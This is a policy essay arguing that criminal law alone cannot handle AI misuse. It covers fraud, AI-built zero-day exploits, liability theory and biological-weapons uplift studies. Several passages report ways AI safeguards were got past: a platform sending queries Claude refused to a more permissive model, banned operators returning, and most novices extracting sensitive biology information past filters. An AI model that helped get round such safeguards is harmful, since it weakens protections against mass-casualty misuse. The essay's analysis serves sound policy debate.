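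Some of the most useful police work reduces what offenders gain, whether or not anyone finds them. When the FBI hears of a fraudulent transfer quickly enough, it asks the banks to freeze the money. In 2025 it did this in 3,900 incidents and saved $679 million, 58% of what the thieves had tried to take. It also warned 3,780 people that they were being defrauded in a cryptocurrency investment scam, and 78% of them hadn't known. But 3,900 incidents is a tiny number compared with a million complaints, and AI could make the most difference by speeding up detection.

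### Does AI help defenders as much as attackers?

In its proposals to Congress, a16z asks for better defences, but it also claims that in cybersecurity "AI does not create net-new incremental risk", because AI makes both attackers and defenders more capable. This inference is weak because one side can improve more or sooner than the other, and an average across all defenders hides the ones who improve least. Just before making the claim, a16z warns that AI lets people with minimal technical skill carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. By a16z's own test of marginal risk, that is a new risk unless the likely victims' defences have improved to match.

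The clearest evidence from 2026 comes from SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), which reported in May on the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working attack on a zero-day. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. This one let the criminals bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. They planned to use it against many targets at once. Google found out and told the maker, who released a fix.

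Both sides can cite this case, because the attackers found a valuable flaw that the defenders had missed, but the defenders stopped them before the mass attack. Google succeeded partly because it has a large team whose job is to watch criminals, and the criminals also made errors that probably hindered them. A near miss like this is weak evidence that the risks cancel out. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* adds that state-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia are also using AI to look for flaws.

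Defenders do have one advantage. A software company can run the best available model over its own code before release and remove flaws that an attacker would otherwise find. If every company did so, attackers might in time have much less to find. Software already in use is harder to protect. AI helps people find flaws and write repairs faster, but thousands of separate organisations must then install each repair, and some run old systems that they are afraid to change. A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. Detection has a similar problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products recognised it.

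a16z's own remedies would help some defenders more than others. It wants the government to buy advanced defensive AI, banks to escape old rules that slow their adoption of it, and AI companies to share information about misuse without fear of antitrust law. All of that is sensible. None of it does much for the kind of small clinic or church that has no security staff, and the extortionist with 17 victims had no need to pick on banks.

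Developers can also give defenders a head start by delaying a model's release, provided that defenders use the time. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model because it feared misuse, according to a Fortune article quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Astral Codex Ten puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the closed ones, which roughly limits how long such a head start can last. Under a16z's programme such delays would remain voluntary.

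Defenders have worse prospects against fraud than against attacks on software, because no patch can protect a lonely or frightened person from being deceived. Banks can delay a suspicious payment and phone companies can block a call, but the FBI warns that synthetic voices and videos are getting harder to detect.

Astral Codex Ten nonetheless argues that governments can wait and see with hacking, because criminals will do billions of dollars of damage, the public will panic, and the government will act long before the internet collapses. This is a harsher version of Andreessen's advice to deal with problems as they emerge, since it accepts that the first victims will suffer the losses that prompt the government to act.

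## Is punishment enough when the harm cannot be undone?

A society can risk waiting for the first losses from fraud, and perhaps from hacking, because most victims can recover. But an engineered epidemic might kill a very large number of people before a court could try whoever started it. It is fair to test Andreessen's argument against this case, because the bioweapon is one of his four examples of things that are already crimes.

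### When safety rules beat liability

The legal economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, asked when the state should make people pay for the accidents they cause and when it should impose safety rules beforehand. His answer, which a law journal published in 1984, turns on four conditions:

- **Knowledge.** If the people who run an activity understand its dangers better than the state does, liability works better, because it leaves the precautions to them.
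- **Ability to pay.** Someone who could never pay for the harm has too little reason to avoid it, which favours rules.
- **Escaping suit.** Someone who expects that nobody will trace the harm to him also has too little reason for care, which again favours rules.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts deal only with the cases in which harm occurs, while a regulator has to watch everyone, so liability is usually cheaper.

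Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) covers people who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. His standard cases are accidents, such as a theatre fire that kills more people than the owner could compensate. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) extends the reasoning to crime. Suppose a person gains 50 from an act that has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the state punishes only when the harm occurs, it can deter him only if he has at least 500 to lose, since 10% of 500 is 50. If it punishes the act itself, 50 is enough. Shavell thinks this is why criminal law punishes attempts. If even that fails because offenders are hard to catch or have little to lose, the state does better to prevent the act physically, for example by fencing a reservoir instead of hunting for poisoners.

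Someone who wants to start an epidemic meets both conditions that favour rules. He can't compensate a million families, and prison can't make the penalty match the harm, because a life sentence is the same length for two murders as for a million. He may also die in the attack or never be found.

The other two conditions support Andreessen's position. Regulators know less about AI models than the companies that build them, and a rule on models burdens many users who mean no harm. Shavell wanted less regulation overall because he thought regulators rarely have the information they need. But in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he concluded that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

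### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, if nobody feared punishment, there would be a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a biological attack that killed a million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that a preventive rule would stop half of the attacks that punishment does not deter.

| Share of attackers whom fear of punishment stops | Expected deaths a year | With the preventive rule as well | Lives the rule saves a year |
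|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 20% | 800 | 400 | 400 |

If the rule also slowed medical research enough to cause 100 deaths a year, it would be a mistake in the first row but well worth having in the second. So whether the rule is worth having depends heavily on how well punishment deters this kind of offender.

The averages also don't show how little a government would learn by waiting. Even with no deterrence, the chance of an attack in any 20-year period would be about 2%. A government that dealt with problems as they emerged would most likely see no attack for 20 years and conclude that its policy was working.

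### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo was a wealthy Japanese religious movement whose members included trained scientists. In the early 1990s, its members tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax but hurt nobody. They then turned to sarin, a chemical nerve agent, and killed people in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Japan's death penalty did not stop them, and in 2018 the country executed the leader and twelve followers. The leaders had expected a police raid and apparently hoped the subway attack would disrupt it, so the prospect of police action may have hastened the killing.

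In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist in the US Army's biodefence programme. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, Ivins carried out the attacks despite having a career and a family to lose, and he avoided trial for the nearly seven years until his death.

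Both cases are closer to the 20% row, but they can't establish a rate because the people whom punishment deters leave no record. Biological attacks are very rare, which could be because deterrence works well or because the attacks are difficult. Aum's biological work failed through lack of skill, with no sign that fear held anyone back. AI matters more if difficulty is the explanation, because it might supply the missing skill but doesn't make prison less frightening.

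### The preventive rules already in the law

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. He said he wanted them for defensive research. Possessing them was not in itself a crime, and the biological weapons statute required prosecutors to prove his purpose, so they convicted him of wire fraud for misrepresenting himself to the supplier. The case supports Andreessen's claim, because a technology-neutral law was enough to punish the misuse. But Congress found such law inadequate, and in 1996 it told the health department to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens.

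After the anthrax letters, Congress went further. An American laboratory that keeps any of the listed pathogens or toxins must now register with the government, follow security and safety rules, and accept inspections, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. Keeping a listed agent without registration is a crime even if the owner means no harm. These rules are preventive and backed by criminal penalties, but they have limits. Ivins worked with anthrax lawfully and might well have passed a background check.

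The rules are weaker for synthetic DNA, which companies make to order and ship to customers. Many American suppliers voluntarily screen orders, checking whether the sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. A 2024 federal framework would have required researchers with federal money to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. Early in 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require the suppliers themselves to screen.

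Anyone who argues from existing law should therefore consider all of it. Andreessen is right when he writes "Create a bioweapon? That's a crime," but the law also requires laboratories to be licensed, and Congress added that requirement because criminal penalties alone were not enough. Andreessen's defenders have a good reply, which is that these rules all govern pathogens, laboratories or DNA, not the textbooks or software a biologist uses. A legislature could tighten all of them without regulating AI developers. Whether that would be sufficient depends on how much of the remaining difficulty of making a bioweapon AI removes.

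### How much AI adds

The models do very well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers practical problems that come up in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access scored about 22% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and did better than 94% of the experts.

That measures what a model knows, but a novice might not be able to extract that knowledge or use it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without biological training computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had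 only 15 to 30 minutes a question. Most participants (89.6%) had little trouble getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them.

Laboratory work gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, who spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked without instruction on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models of the day with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

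This is the best evidence the sceptics have. They ask about marginal risk, and in this trial AI gave roughly no advantage over web search. Mouton, Lucas and Guest had reached a similar result at RAND in 2024, when teams planning a hypothetical attack on paper did no better with the models of that time than with the internet alone. Participants in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any model, and those with AI found it less helpful as the weeks went by. If the real obstacle is handling cells and equipment, better written instructions won't remove it.

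But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made finishing the core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. If the same ratio applied to the chance of an attack, which is far from certain, even this modest increase would raise the expected deaths in the example from 1,000 to 1,320, though anything from 690 to 2,350 would be compatible with the data.

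Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, doubt that hands-on skill is much of a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry well enough to build a bomb, and they warn that safety assessments that rely on such barriers create a false sense of security. His case shows that a determined person can get past the barrier, but not how many people it stops, and growing viruses takes different skills from making explosives.

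The trial's models are also out of date. Anthropic now says that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, and that it can't give the same assurance about its current ones. Anthropic called the stricter protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 precautionary. It went much further with Claude Fable 5, which launched with almost all biology queries blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it loses money by blocking queries, which is some evidence that its worry is sincere but not that the danger is real.

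### Five cases with no clear criminal

In its threat report of 10 September 2026, Anthropic described five groups or individuals who had used Claude for biological research that might also serve a weapons programme. All of them evaded Anthropic's ban on using Claude from certain countries.

In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The application described the research as civilian, but a military institute would carry out the work. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised their locations. Its developer had set it up to send any question Claude refused to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

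Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals, but the filters limited him to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. A third user had a newer model draft an entire grant application on pox viruses in about an hour. The filters allowed that project, which aimed to weaken a virus, and two others on venoms and toxins, which had largely medical aims.

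Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that nobody announces a plan to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way".

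A prosecutor could do very little with these cases. The biological weapons statute depends on the purpose of the work, which Anthropic could not determine, and a state that finances such research will not extradite the people doing it. Anthropic itself concluded that filters can't detect intent either, and that companies should offer their models' most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution they have verified. Such verification would effectively be a licence issued by a company. The platform's fallback to a rival model shows how weak this safeguard is when only one company adopts it. Common Dreams quoted Representative Greg Casar complaining that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

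### What the critics wrote

Some replies to Andreessen's essay address its passage on crime directly, though not in much depth. *Why AI may not save the world*, written by someone who works in private equity, quotes the passage in full and agrees that nobody can stop AI, but still calls for regulation that promotes safety without holding back progress. A guest essay in Daily Maverick calls misuse a certainty but mostly restates Andreessen's points. Alan Jacobs's notes cover the whole essay.

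The most developed argument against relying on existing law comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who never mentions Andreessen. In July 2023, seven weeks after Andreessen's essay appeared, Bengio (2023) asked a Senate committee for regulation that gives the most severe risks the most scrutiny. A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he responded to people who think that companies will build only well-behaved AI and that existing laws are sufficient. There he focuses on companies and AI systems and hardly discusses criminals.

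Bengio argues that fossil fuel companies, and drug companies in the days of thalidomide, found it profitable to leave the public with the risk. AI developers who are unsure how dangerous their systems are can easily persuade themselves that they will find a solution in time. Lawyers also find loopholes that keep to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and legislators close them afterwards. An AI more capable than the best legal team would find more loopholes, and Bengio doubts that society would get many chances to close them.

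The part about loopholes depends on a superhuman AI with aims of its own, which Andreessen thinks is a fantasy. Readers who agree with him can set that part aside, but the point about repeated patching still holds. Andreessen's own fallback, "if a new bad use is identified, we ban that use", would patch the law after the harm, which works only if the harm leaves society able to try again.

Elsewhere Bengio considers the hope that well-intentioned people with AI will outnumber and defeat the bad ones, which is close to Andreessen's plan for defence. He answers that numbers matter less than who has the advantage, because an attacker can prepare a pathogen in secret and release it at once, while the defenders still have to find a cure. This seems right about cures, but less clearly so about air filtration, protective equipment and early detection, which a government can have in place beforehand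 and which also help against natural epidemics.

### Between a ban and no rule

Andreessen thinks restriction can't work without tyranny because the AI cat is "obviously already out of the bag", a line quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023). Bengio partly agrees, writing that most of the science needed for human-level AI may already be public. But he says this doesn't make regulation pointless, since even lowering the odds of a catastrophe would be a gain.

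There are several kinds of rule between a ban and nothing, and open-weight models affect them very unequally:

| Rule | Who has to comply | What open-weight models do to it |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening and laboratory registration | Suppliers and laboratories | Very little, because an attacker still needs the material |
| Verified access to a model's biological abilities | Companies that run models for customers | Refused users can download a model instead |
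| Tests before release, with a power to block | A few developers of the most capable models | It works only until somebody publishes a comparable model, perhaps abroad |
| Controls on advanced chips | Chip makers and large data centres | It slows the training of new models but not the use of old ones |

None of these needs a world government that watches every computer, because few organisations can afford to train the most capable models and few companies make the chips. Andreessen's claim is true of the narrower task of getting a model back once it is public. As Bengio notes, nobody can repair a flaw in a model that people have already downloaded. A rule on release therefore has to apply before publication. It also helps only for the few months until open-weight models catch up, and it would control fewer things if training became cheaper. The first row of the table doesn't have this weakness.

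Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, follows Andreessen's recipe, but the crimes it tells prosecutors to put first are ones that victims usually survive.

Anthropic, by contrast, suggests in a policy framework that the largest developers should have to test their models for a set of catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, show how they have reduced those risks, publish the results, and answer to an agency with authority to act. Revenue and spending thresholds would exempt small companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The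 wait is meant to keep AI development from running out of control and would do little to stop criminals.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. This is Andreessen's Bootlegger charge again, and Anthropic does stand to gain if rules keep out its competitors. The thresholds weaken the charge where startups are concerned, but a rival big enough to threaten Anthropic would also be big enough to fall under the rules. Shavell's worry about regulators' knowledge applies too, because an agency that blocks a model has to judge a danger that the developers themselves say they can't measure with confidence.

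The two sides are closer on testing than they sound, because a16z has also suggested federal tests for dangerous capabilities. They disagree about what should happen when a model fails one. Under a16z's programme, the developer could release the model anyway, and the government would have to rely on DNA suppliers, laboratories and the police to stop anyone who misused it.
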